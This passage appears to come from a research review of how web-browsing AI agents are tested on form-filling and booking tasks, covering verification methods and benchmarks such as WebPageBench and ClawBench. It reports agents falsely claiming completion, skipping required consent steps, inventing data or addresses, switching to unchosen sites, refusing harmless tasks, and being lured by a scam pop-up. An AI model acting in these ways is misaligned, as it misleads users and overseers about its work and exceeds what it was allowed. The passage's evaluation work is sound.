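| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
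| Qwen-3 4B, no extra training | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the oldest design | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on all but the minimal design | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

The same model, given screenshots with numbered boxes, succeeded about eight times as often on the fourth design as on the oldest. When it was given the page's code instead, its scores across the six designs stayed within about seven points of each other. Each score covers 103 test tasks attempted three times, so luck alone could produce a gap of several points between the best and worst designs, but hardly the 19-point gap seen with screenshots. The code probably changes less than the appearance from one design to another, and old pages tend to have simpler code.

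An agent's average score doesn't show how sensitive the agent is to the design. With numbered boxes, Gemma-3 12B averaged 11.0% and Qwen-3 VL 8B averaged 11.9%, but Gemma's scores varied by 7.4 points between designs and Qwen's by 18.8. Low scores can also make an agent look robust. With plain screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B's scores varied by one point because it almost never succeeded on any design.

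Training on a single design made the text-only model worse on unfamiliar ones. After training on the oldest pages, Qwen-3 4B gained one point on those and lost nine on the newest, where its success rate fell by about half. This supports the suspicion that HTML-T5's 99% on MiniWoB's flight form is a poor guide to how it would do on another airline's form. Training on five designs raised the model's score on the sixth, which it had not seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. The model also had about five times as many recorded runs to learn from, so variety may not account for all of the gain. A lack of data can't easily explain the drop after training on one design, though, since the model did better on the newest pages with no training at all.

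Ishmam and Marino compared only small models, of 4 to 12 billion parameters, across the designs. GPT-5, which they used to record the training runs, completed 757 of 768 tasks across all six designs, but it followed plans that drew on the correct answers and that people had refined. GPT-5 could clearly operate old and new pages with such plans, but this doesn't show how often it would have worked out the steps without them.

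### Failed loads and slow scripts

An agent can also fail on a familiar page that doesn't load properly. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) tested this in *WAREX* with a tool that alters the traffic between the agent and the website. The tool requires no changes to the agent or the site, so it works with existing benchmarks. They used it with GPT-4o agents on 660 tasks from WebArena, 112 from REAL (copies of well-known sites) and 643 from WebVoyager (15 live sites).

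The researchers first ran the agents with the tool switched on but no faults. Success rates did not fall, so the tool wasn't causing failures. They then added two kinds of error. The network error delayed the page by ten seconds and showed an error message in its place. The server error returned code 500, which indicates a fault on the website's side. They expected agents to refresh the page in both cases, as a person would, and repeated the tests with a prompt that told them to refresh.

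| Success rate | No fault | Network error | Network error, refresh prompt | Server error | Server error, refresh prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agents mostly gave up after a network or server error. They took an average of only about three steps after either one, compared with 12.6 in runs without faults, and after network errors they often reported that the task was impossible. The refresh prompt recovered 39% of the points lost to network errors and about half of those lost to server errors.

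WebVoyager's agent behaved differently because its harness sends it to Google when something goes wrong. This works fairly well if one site has a server error, since the agent can start again from the search page, but it doesn't help when the connection appears to be down. The new prompt told the agent to refresh instead, and its success rate after network errors rose from 2% back to 41%. The improvement after server errors is less certain, because the paper's table gives a gain of 11 points and its text gives a gain of 0.25.

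The refresh prompt did not improve task completion under network errors on REAL. With it, the agent kept going for three times as many steps, 19.0 instead of 6.3, but completed four tasks instead of five.

Kara and colleagues also delayed the scripts that make parts of a page work, so that some buttons and images were missing or broken. The effect depended on the software that controlled the browser. Agents using Playwright did notably worse once delays passed five seconds, while the WebVoyager agent, which uses Selenium, got worse only beyond 30 seconds. A ten-second delay coincided with a two-point gain on WebVoyager. The researchers note that WebVoyager's live sites load many scripts, so delaying five of them makes little difference. An agent could therefore fail on a slow flight form with one harness and succeed with another, even with the same model choosing the actions.

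In a separate test on REAL, the tool added a pop-up offering free bitcoin, with a large button that led to an unrelated prank site. The GPT-4o agent clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks. Some agents then continued as if nothing had happened, and one searched for a laptop on the prank site. The researchers reported that pop-ups with an ordinary close button caused few problems.

GPT-4o is an old model, and 12.4% is a poor result on WebArena even without faults, so current agents may recover better. Refreshing is also a riskier remedy for forms. It is harmless when a page never loaded, but it can erase the entries in a half-completed booking form, and after the agent has pressed Book it may send the order twice.

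### Are the added faults realistic?

Faults on real sites may be rarer or milder than those in these experiments. For example, an airline could not stay in business if 35% of clicks on its site failed. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are simplified versions of what happens on real sites. Kara and colleagues chose their faults from studies of common web failures, but those studies date from 2005 to 2011 and are weak evidence of how often such faults occur now.

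Deliberately adding faults makes it possible to identify causes. Ishmam and Marino argue that live tests of changing designs would take years, during which the correct answers would change too. They kept the tasks and data the same, so a 19-point gap between designs must come from the designs.

The objection limits how the numbers can be used, but it doesn't undermine this reasoning. The experiments measure how much an agent's success rate falls when a fault occurs. Estimating the loss in ordinary use requires multiplying that fall by how often the fault occurs. The network error lowered the success rate of WebVoyager's agent by 40 points, but if such errors affected one run in 50, its average success rate would fall by only 0.8 points. An unfamiliar layout affects every run on that site, so a much smaller loss per run could matter more. If a site's new design lowers the agent's success rate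 there by ten points, that loss lasts until someone retrains or adjusts the agent.

Even good estimates of these frequencies wouldn't account for changes that occur together. Bai and colleagues applied one change at a time, so their results don't show whether a pop-up and failing clicks on the same page reduce an agent's performance by more than the sum of their separate effects.

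## Checking whether the final action took effect

An agent can report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. Bai and colleagues could count these false reports in their experiments only because they checked the sites separately.

Researchers have four common ways to decide whether a run succeeded. They can accept the agent's claim that it completed the task, inspect the site's final state, search the site's log of events from the run, or use a language model, called a judge model, to assess the record of the run. The same run can pass one of these checks and fail another.

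### What each kind of evidence misses

In the invented flight booking, the agent falsely reports success while a red message on the page still shows that the second passenger's date of birth is missing. A program that checks the airline's database finds no booking, and an event log contains a click on Book but no completed payment. A judge model could mark the task as a success or a failure, depending on whether it gives more weight to the agent's report or to the red message.

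For a write task such as booking a flight, it makes sense to check the final state, since the user wants the booking to exist. MiniWoB does this, and WebShop bases its reward only on what the agent bought. However, the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. If an agent books the wrong ticket, cancels it for a fee and then books the right one, the database may contain one correct booking and no record of the fee. The checking program may also look only at the records it expects to change. If it checks only flights, an agent that books the right flight and an unwanted hire car passes.

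An event log records the intermediate steps, but researchers can usually obtain one only from a site they built or modified. They rarely have access to a live site's log or database, so tests on live sites, including ClawBench, tend to use a judge model.

| Evidence | Failed runs it can pass | Successful runs it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completion claim | Any run in which the agent wrongly reports success | Runs that end without a claim |
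| Final state | Runs with a harmful step or an unwanted extra that leaves the expected records correct | Runs with a valid result that the program doesn't recognise |
| Event log | Runs in which a later step undoes a correct one, if the check ignores order | Runs that take a valid route without an expected event |
| Judge model | Runs with a convincing report or a small wrong detail | Runs in which the judge misreads the page or invents a requirement |

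### An event log for a rail booking

*WebPageBench*, from September 2026, uses event logs to determine whether a task succeeded. It has 152 tasks on six simulated sites: a marketplace, a bookshop, a grocery service, a rail ticket site, a hotel search site and a store for personal documents. The sites are in Russian and imitate well-known platforms without the brand names, so that an agent can't rely on memorized details of a particular site.

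When an agent selects a city or adds something to the basket, the page writes an event to the log, with details such as the item and the quantity. Each task specifies which events must appear in the log and what details they must contain. The tasks have 521 of these conditions in total, an average of 3.4 per task. The agent succeeds only if the log meets every condition for the task, and this check doesn't use a language model.

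In one task, the agent has to buy an economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg for one passenger, add it to the basket and pay. The seven conditions cover the departure city, the destination, the date, the train, the tariff, the basket and the payment. If the agent gets only the tariff wrong, it meets six of the seven conditions and scores 0. Partial credit would give it 86%, even though the user would have the wrong ticket. A developer can still use the individual conditions to see that the tariff was the only mistake.

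The payment condition requires an event that records a successful payment, so an agent can't meet it just by pressing the button. The invented flight booking needed this check.

The log check has weaknesses too. It ignores the order of events, and most conditions require only one matching event anywhere in the log. An agent that selected the economy tariff, switched to a more expensive one and then paid would apparently pass, because the economy event would still be in the log. The check is more reliable for quantities because it uses the last recorded amount, so an agent asked for two units fails if it adds a third. The published rules also list only events that must happen, so an agent that bought an unwanted extra might pass. The researchers have not yet tested whether an agent could trigger the right events without doing the task.

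### Claimed and confirmed successes

The researchers ran 24 combinations of model and harness once on each of the 152 tasks, and recorded the agents' claims of completion separately from the log check results. The table shows seven of these combinations. Both versions of Fara-1.5, a smaller model, worked from screenshots alone.

| Model and harness | Tasks claimed complete | Tasks confirmed by the log | Share of claims that were true | Tasks confirmed but not claimed |
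|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 95% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, Ouroboros with fresh memory | 86.8% | 79.6% | 92% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% | 82% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% | 99% | 11.8% |
| Fara-1.5-9B | 57.2% | 63.8% | 86% | 14.5% |
| Fara-1.5-27B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 88% | 7.2% |

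In the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6-luna claimed to have completed every task, but according to the log it had completed only 59%. In OpenHands, it claimed to have completed 64% and completed 63%. With one run of 152 tasks, the difference between the 59% and 63% completion rates could easily be chance. But 95% of its claims of success were correct in OpenHands, compared with 59% in OpenManus.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the harness ends a run. All four models that ran in OpenManus claimed success on at least 97% of the tasks. A run counts as a claim if the harness signalled completion, for instance through a "done" action, even if the model never wrote that it had bought the ticket. If a harness gives the model no other way to stop, a model that gives up is also counted as claiming success.

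Some agents made the opposite mistake and completed tasks without reporting it. Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenHands failed to report 18 of its 87 confirmed successes, and several agents that used only screenshots failed to report between one in nine and one in four of theirs. On a real site, a user who thinks a purchase has failed may repeat it and pay twice.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes the same problem in embodied agents, which move through a physical or simulated space. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 episodes but didn't report having done so in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving.

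Comparing only the totals can hide both false claims and unclaimed successes. Fara-1.5-27B claimed to have completed 95 tasks and the log recorded 95 successes, but 11 of the claims were false and 11 of the successes went unclaimed.

AI companies have started to measure false claims by their own models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's published evaluations of its Claude 5 models include a score for false claims that a task is complete. In them, Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents it delegates work to (subagents) without verifying them. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming among the model's misaligned behaviours in coding work.

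### Changing only the date control

*WebPageBench* can also replace one control on a page while keeping the instruction and the conditions the same. The researchers wrote 65 of the tasks by hand and made the other 87 by altering 25 of those. Seventy of the altered versions replace one control, five replace three, and 12 only switch the site to a dark colour scheme.

One rail task requires a ticket for 4 October 2026. On the original page, the agent clicks the day in a pop-up calendar. One altered version uses the browser's own date field, so the agent has to convert the date to the numeric format the field expects. In another, the agent types the date as text, with the day first. All three controls write the same event to the log, so the same check works for each.

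To measure the effect of changing a control, researchers would subtract the success rate on the altered tasks from the success rate on their originals. A large difference would show that the control matters, since the instruction and the check are identical. The paper does not report this difference yet, because the published results combine originals and altered versions. Even once reported, the difference won't fully explain why an agent failed, because a new control also changes the page's code, the number of actions and the position of elements on the screen.

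The altered versions also make the 152 tasks less varied than they seem. All 45 hotel tasks come from eight originals, so an agent that struggles with one feature of the hotel site could fail many tasks for the same reason.

### Judge models and experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic verdicts with expert verdicts on 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. The agents used four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No judge model had a precision above 70%, so the experts disagreed with at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful.

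The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For every 100 real successes, the rules passed about 67 runs, of which 56 were real successes and 11 were failures, so an agent's measured success rate would be only about two-thirds of its true rate.

Lù and colleagues describe grading errors that include passing an agent that left a box of cereal in the cart without buying it, and failing a correct answer about Acadia. The cereal error is the kind that matters most for write tasks, because the agent had done everything except the final action.

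Judges make some of these mistakes because they rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claimed to have changed a booking or issued a refund when the database showed otherwise. The agents worked by sending requests to a database, not by using web pages. Five judge models had to distinguish the false claims from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best judge scored 0.58 when it read the whole run and 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification.

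A simple classifier based on word patterns did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it flagged one run in ten for human review, it caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged were real successes, so it is useful for choosing which runs to review but too inaccurate to decide whether a booking went through.

A judge that sees screenshots can still believe an agent's false account. *OSReward* (2026) includes a failed run in which the judge trusted the agent even though the command required by the task never appeared in the terminal. In another failed run, the agent opened the right page on Yahoo Finance but misread a figure, so a judge would have had to read the small text correctly to notice the error.

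*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a better judge, which lists the task's requirements before it receives the run, so that the agent's actions don't influence the list. For each requirement, it picks out the most relevant screenshots and gives these priority over the agent's claims. It also searches separately for side effects, such as a warranty the user didn't ask for.

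Rosset and colleagues' judge marked between 1% and 8% of failed runs as successful, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for a later one called WebJudge. They credit the lower rate to their design as a whole, but their judge also used a newer model (GPT-5.2) than the standard versions of the other two.

False passes inflate the scores of weak agents most. Suppose a judge recognises every success but also passes 45% of failures. An agent that actually succeeds on 20% of tasks would score 56%, and one that succeeds on 80% would score 89%. The gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 33.

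Rosset and colleagues also score the agent's work separately from the result. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page may earn full marks for its work, even though the result counts as a failure because the user didn't get the product. The separate scores help developers tell whether an agent needs a password or needs to get better at choosing products.

### Failures that were really successes

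Benchmarks also mark some successful runs as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. The agent had completed the task in 16 of these runs, and the task itself was broken in the other seven. Five more runs were unclear.

WebArena's answer matching wrongly rejected five of the 23 WebArena runs in the sample. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five requested book recommendations. Some tasks were broken, including a restaurant search that ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, and a request for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

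The review found no runs wrongly marked as failures among 24 from WorkArena, a test of office tasks in business software. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in the software, which is closer to checking a booking than matching an answer's text is. With only 24 runs, the true rate of these errors could still be above 10%.

A check can miss many of an agent's successes even when only a modest share of the runs it marks as failures actually succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 25 of 100 runs. If the rules recognised 55.9% of successes, the figure from Lù and colleagues, they would miss 11 of the 25, but these would make up only 13% of the runs marked as failures. That is close to the 10.7% of reviewed runs that Dong and colleagues counted as unrecognised successes. However, the two studies overlap, since 93 of the 150 reviewed runs came from the earlier collection.

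Reviewers did not always agree about the failures. Two groups of people and two language models labelled the same 104 runs, which included every run that the models had disagreed about. Depending on the reviewer, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model found eight unrecognised successes instead of 14, and the other found six instead of 10. Dong and colleagues did not review runs that the benchmarks had passed, so their results don't show whether the scores are too low overall.

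*WebArena Verified* repaired some of these checks. It audited all 812 WebArena tasks and clarified ambiguous instructions. It also replaced simple text matching with comparisons that allow for differences in format, and it checks the site's stored data when a task is supposed to change something. This reduced false failures by about 11% for the one agent it evaluated.

### Completing a task within the rules

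An agent can make the right booking in an unacceptable way, for example by paying before the user has approved the price. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could follow rules about how they act while completing 375 tasks in business software. Some of the 3,057 rules limit which parts of the site the agent may visit or forbid it to make up information, and others require it to ask for the user's consent before certain steps. The agent sees the relevant rules along with every view of the page.

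Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. A task counted as complete if any of three attempts succeeded. When all three attempts had to succeed within the rules, the best agent completed 5% of tasks. All the agents used GPT-4o, so current agents may do much better.

In one task, the agent has to create a group called "n-lab" on a software-development site and invite four members. It must ask permission before pressing "Create group" and again before pressing "Invite". The agent that completed the most tasks, 34%, broke consent rules 37 times, while another that completed 26% broke them four times. Levy and colleagues suspect that the first agent, which learns from its earlier runs, had learned to finish tasks quickly without asking permission.

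A program checks whether the agent's request for consent resembles the required wording, and a simulated user always says yes, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would stop if the user refused. An agent could also follow the rule without giving the user a real chance to catch a mistake. If it had added the wrong person to a group, for example, it might satisfy the rule by asking permission to press "Create group" without listing the members.

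Other rules catch mistakes that a check of the final state could miss. One agent was asked only to create an account named "Green Solutions Inc.", but it also filled in unrelated fields with invented details. A program that looked only for an account with the right name would have passed the agent.

Agents completed 18.2% of tasks without breaking a rule when they had one rule to follow, but only 7.1% when they had more than five. Some decline is inevitable because each extra rule is another chance to fail.

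### Before and after the final click

A good check begins before the agent presses Book. The agent compares the form with the user's original words, looks for anything the user didn't request, such as travel insurance ticked by default, and notes existing bookings so that it can recognise a new one later. Because booking costs money, the agent then shows the user the booking details and total price, and waits for an answer.

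After the click, the agent needs to look at the page again. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, describes runs in which the agent tried to save, send or submit something and declared the task complete without looking again. In other runs, the agent confirmed that a file or record existed but didn't check its contents.

A thank-you page can appear even when the agent has booked the wrong day, so the agent should open the booking itself and compare its details with the user's request again. It should also check that the user's account shows exactly one new booking. If the page shows no clear result, the agent should check the account before trying again, since the first attempt may have gone through. If the result is still unclear, the agent should report that and let the user decide whether to retry.

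Some indirect evidence suggests that such checks help. In Advani's study, false claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways and produced only 15 false claims, so the independent checks may not explain the difference. If every successful airline run ended with a claim of success, about one in nine such claims was false.

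A check at the end would come too late for some runs. Of the 122 genuine failures that Dong and colleagues identified, 36 came mainly from repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Only 12 failures came mainly from stopping too early or checking the result badly. Dong and colleagues counted only the earliest decisive error in each run, so a final check might still have caught other failures, such as some of the 18 in which the agent departed from its instructions.

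None of these studies ran the same agent on the same forms with and without a final check. *WebPageBench* would suit such an experiment because it records claims and results separately. A check after payment should reduce false claims but leave the number of correct purchases much the same. A check before payment could increase correct purchases, because the agent could still change the tariff.

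## Trials on live websites

*ClawBench* tests agents on tasks that submit data to live websites, such as ordering food, booking appointments, applying for jobs and getting insurance quotes. It has 153 tasks on 144 sites. To avoid placing real orders, it lets the agent press the final button and then blocks the request that the browser sends.

### Pressing Place Order without ordering

The tasks came from people who listed websites they regularly use and suggested things to do there. A person first completed each task in the test browser and identified the request that would commit it, such as the one sent when a customer presses Place Order. When an agent sends a matching request, the test software records its contents and blocks the request. Everything before that point, including page loads, searches and logins, happens on the real site.

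In one *ClawBench* task, the agent must order a Pad Thai on Uber Eats for delivery to the user's home, with the note "no peanuts". It has 30 minutes and acts for an invented user, Alex Green, who has a Toronto address, a CV, an email account and a fake payment card. According to the documentation, the agent passes only if it reaches the final checkout step with exactly one Pad Thai, the right address and the note about peanuts.

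A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares each agent run with the person's run to decide whether the agent passed. It can use video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and a list of browser actions. An agent can pass without sending the final request, for example if signing up for an account requires phone verification and the agent has completed every step before that. Some tasks, including the Pad Thai order, have a placeholder instead of a description of the final request, so no request can match it.

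These exceptions affect many of the results. The software caught a final request in 111 of the 1,224 runs, but the judge passed 215. At least 104 of those passes therefore depend on the judge's reading of the run, with no recorded order or application to confirm them.

*ClawBench* aims to exclude tasks that require a code sent to a phone or a government ID check, as well as tasks whose effects can't be prevented by blocking a single request. Many real errands are like this, so the benchmark is easier than everyday life in that respect.

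### One task in three for the best model

| Model | Success rate | Median time per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 10 minutes | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 10 minutes | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 29 minutes | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 12 minutes | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 10 minutes | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 16 minutes | $3.34 |
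| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 3 minutes | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 8 minutes | $0.11 |

People took a median of about four and a half minutes per task. Of the 153 tasks, 68 were solved by none of the eight models, and no task was solved by all of them. Even a user who knew which model to pick for each task would have completed only 85, or 56%.

GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% is weak evidence of how well it fills in forms, because in at least half of its runs the browser sent no web requests, so the agent can't have opened a page. It ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. The researchers mention that agents sometimes refused harmless tasks on safety grounds, but they don't count refusals by model. Nearly half of GLM-5's runs hit the 30-minute limit, so it might have scored higher with more time.

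No model completed more than four of the 13 travel tasks, and GLM-5 completed none. Job searches went worse, with one success in 48 attempts in a breakdown covering six of the models. Job applications consist largely of forms, but these failures are weak evidence about form-filling because the job sites Indeed and ZipRecruiter were among those that blocked agents, so some attempts may have ended before the agent reached a form.

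### The gap from WebArena and OSWorld

The researchers compare these results with the same models' reported scores on WebArena and on OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer software in a virtual machine. The *ClawBench* scores are far lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.8% on *ClawBench*, while its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above 50% on WebArena even in the weaker of the two harnesses compared earlier. The researchers conclude that strong performance on the established benchmarks "does not transfer" to write tasks on live sites.

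The drop is a reason not to treat a WebArena score as a forecast of performance on live sites, but it doesn't show that live sites caused the lower scores. The older scores come from other reports, which probably used different harnesses. The tasks also differ, since WebArena includes many lookups and much of OSWorld doesn't involve the web. GPT-5.4's low score is the clearest case of another cause, because the model usually stopped before it could run into trouble with a website.

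### Why the best model failed

The researchers read through 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 102 failures. Some had more than one cause, so the counts add up to 29.

| Cause | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-bot wall | 8 | A bot check on Zotero rejected the automated browser |
| Stopped before submission | 7 | The agent left an AutoTrader listing partly filled in |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | The agent entered an email address on Instacart and went no further |
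| Wrong product variant | 4 | The judge objected to the box of chicken nuggets ordered on DoorDash |
| Endless loop | 3 | The agent made 1,204 actions on Airbnb before time ran out |
| Invented value | 2 | The agent gave the charity Make-A-Wish a made-up phone number |

If the sample is typical, anti-bot walls account for about 31 of the 102 failures. Excluding those tasks would raise the model's success rate from 33% to about 42%. If the model had met no walls and completed all of those tasks, its success rate would have been about 54%. Both estimates are rough because the sample has only 26 runs, and walls could account for anywhere from a sixth to a half of all failures. Still, walls don't seem to explain most of the shortfall.

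The list does not include wrong dates, wrong airport codes or values entered in the wrong field. Agents may still make these errors on live sites, since many runs ended before the agent had completed a form. The wrong variants are the kind of error that agents made most often in WebShop.

Failed runs usually involved many actions. Among the runs that got started, Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued a median of 120 browser commands when it failed and 64 when it succeeded. On the Doodle task that GPT-5.4 abandoned, Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly sent an invalid command, and 125 of its 163 turns ended in the same error message.

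Some agents switched sites when they met an obstacle. GLM-5 had to apply for a flat on Zillow but couldn't get past a human-verification check, so it moved to another rental site and stopped there without applying. Other agents used DoorDash instead of Uber Eats. If such a purchase went through, the user could pay a different price and end up with an account at a company they hadn't chosen.

### Two orders that never went through

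In one of the seven runs that stopped before submission, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from Soko Glam, a skincare shop. It put two suitable products in the cart for $46, opened the checkout page, and entered an email address and a name. The record ends partway through typing the street name, less than three minutes into the run. The researchers describe this as a failure to commit, because every earlier step was correct.

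The test may also have cut the run short. During checkout, the shop's page sent a draft order with the address, city and phone number still blank, and the test software misidentified it as the final request. A run can end when the software catches that request. If the agent had only hesitated, it would probably have finished typing the street name first.

The DoorDash task was to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets with the fastest delivery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the restaurant, switched to the right menu, chose the sauces and put both items in the cart. It wrote "Both items are correct" and went on to the checkout page, but never selected a delivery speed or placed the order. The software caught a request that couldn't have bought anything because it lacked the number identifying the cart.

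The researchers call this a false completion. However, the message they quote is about the contents of the cart, and it was true according to the instruction as printed. The judge counted the 20-piece box as the wrong variant, apparently because it was checking for two boxes of ten. The request's name, "dropoffOptions", also suggests that the page was only loading its delivery choices, so this run may have ended early for the same reason as the Soko Glam run.

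A customer would have received nothing in either case, but neither run is good evidence for the researchers' broader claim that agents hesitate at the last step. They report that six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation without completing the task. If the software ended some of those runs too soon, the agents hesitated less often than the researchers report.

### Passes that a user might reject

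The judge also passed some runs that wouldn't have satisfied a real customer. In one, Qwen 3.5 had to get car insurance quotes from Insurify, a site for American drivers, which rejected Alex Green's Toronto postcode. The agent entered 10001, a New York code, instead and worked through about 40 screens in eight minutes. When the month box for the date of birth didn't accept its input, it typed the whole date, which the site accepted.

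The agent recovered from a difficult date field, which agents in earlier tests struggled to do. But a quote for a driver in New York is useless to one in Toronto, and a false address could invalidate a policy. The agent should have stopped and reported that the site doesn't cover Canada. The judge also passed the run with the made-up phone number for Make-A-Wish, although its explanation mentioned the number and the researchers list it among the failures.

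The judge is the same model as the top-scoring agent, so it could favour that agent's runs. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers and found no sign of favouritism. The reviewers passed 53 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and the judge passed 51, and they agreed on 93% of the verdicts.

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 85% of GPT-5.4's runs because both failed nearly all of them. The judge passed 10 runs and the reviewers passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they never passed the same run. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewers 92% of the time. GPT-5.4's overall score is low by either count, but the judge's verdicts can't be used to identify which tasks the model completed.

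Each model attempted each task only once, in a single harness called OpenClaw, and all eight models now have stronger successors.

### Newer models on the second version

A second version, released in May 2026, has 130 newer tasks across 63 platforms, by *ClawBench*'s count. Scoring now has two stages. A program first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request, and a judge model then compares the request's contents with the instruction. Under the lenient rule, the judge rejects only requests that contradict the instruction. Under the strict rule, it also rejects ambiguous requests. In June, the *ClawBench* documentation listed these as the top four models, all in a harness called Hermes.

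| Model | Sent the final request | Passed the lenient rule | Passed the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

Of the 71 final requests that Claude Opus 4.7 sent, 13 contradicted the instruction, 26 were ambiguous and 32 clearly matched it. If the judge read them correctly, between 18% and 55% of the orders, bookings and applications the agent tried to submit were wrong. The range is wide, perhaps because some requests identify a product or time slot only by an internal number, which the judge can't interpret. A wrong submission is often worse for the user than none, since someone has to cancel it.

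These figures can't show how much agents improved after the first version, because the tasks, the harness, the judge and the rules all changed. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is also one of the models tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since June, which would very probably score higher.

An agent's score can depend more on its harness than on its model. In the *ClawBench* results of 11 May, GLM-5.1 sent the right final request in 48.5% of tasks with Hermes and in none with OpenClaw. Its predecessor, GLM-5, had passed 24.2% of the tasks in the benchmark's first version with OpenClaw, so the zero was probably due to a fault in the set-up rather than the model's inability to use websites.

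### Reading and writing on 452 sites

In 2025, Skyvern's *Web Bench* compared agents on write tasks and on read tasks, which only involve finding information. It has 5,750 tasks on 452 of the world's thousand most visited sites. People checked every result. The agents did better than the testers expected on read tasks, but all did much worse on write tasks.

Skyvern, which sells browser agents, helped design the test and ran several rival models on its own browser infrastructure. Its product came first on write tasks. The ranking therefore deserves some suspicion. The gap between read and write tasks is more believable, since it appeared for every agent, including Skyvern's.

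Part of that gap comes from problems other than form filling. Skyvern's write tasks include logging in, entering security codes and downloading files, so they require an account more often than read tasks do. A site that lets anyone read its prices may block an automated browser at the login page. An agent could therefore do badly on write tasks even if it typed every value into the right field.

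According to Skyvern, agents failed write tasks mainly because they mistook unfinished tasks for finished ones or couldn't find the right element on the page, such as the button that closes a pop-up. Some pressed Submit and treated the form as sent when a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, had appeared instead. WebPageBench counted the same kind of overclaim on mock sites.

### Walls, logins and banners

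Skyvern separates mistakes by the agent from what it calls infrastructure failures, which are blocked sites, captchas, and login services that detect an automated browser. The distinction is useful to developers because training a model to operate calendars won't get it into a site that blocks automated browsers. A user trying to buy a plane ticket is left without one in either case.

*ClawBench* counts a run that ends at an unsolved captcha as a failure, and it prompts the agent not to ask the user for confirmation or further information. Such a failure doesn't necessarily mean the agent performed badly. Site owners are entitled to keep automated visitors out, and a blocked agent should stop and tell the user, but *ClawBench* gives no credit for this.

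The test conditions probably made logins harder than in ordinary use. Each *ClawBench* run started in a fresh browser with no history or saved logins. An agent built into a user's own browser may find the user already signed in and available to answer a security check. That would help with the five runs that got stuck at login, though some of those agents may simply have stopped. It would help less with the runs in which the agent reached the last step of checkout.

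Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserArena*, collected 109 tasks from paid participants, who watched two agents attempt each task and voted for the better one. Participants also marked individual steps as right or wrong. Failed captchas and similar checks came up in about 7% of the comments the researchers analysed. The tasks were mostly lookups, so the share could well be higher for bookings. The travel site Expedia showed the agents a captcha so reliably that the researchers used it for a separate study of how agents react to one.

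They also gave five models 80 tasks each on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page. One of the five, o4-mini, also read all the records, including its own, to determine what happened.

| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it, if noticed | Reported the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 8% | 3% |
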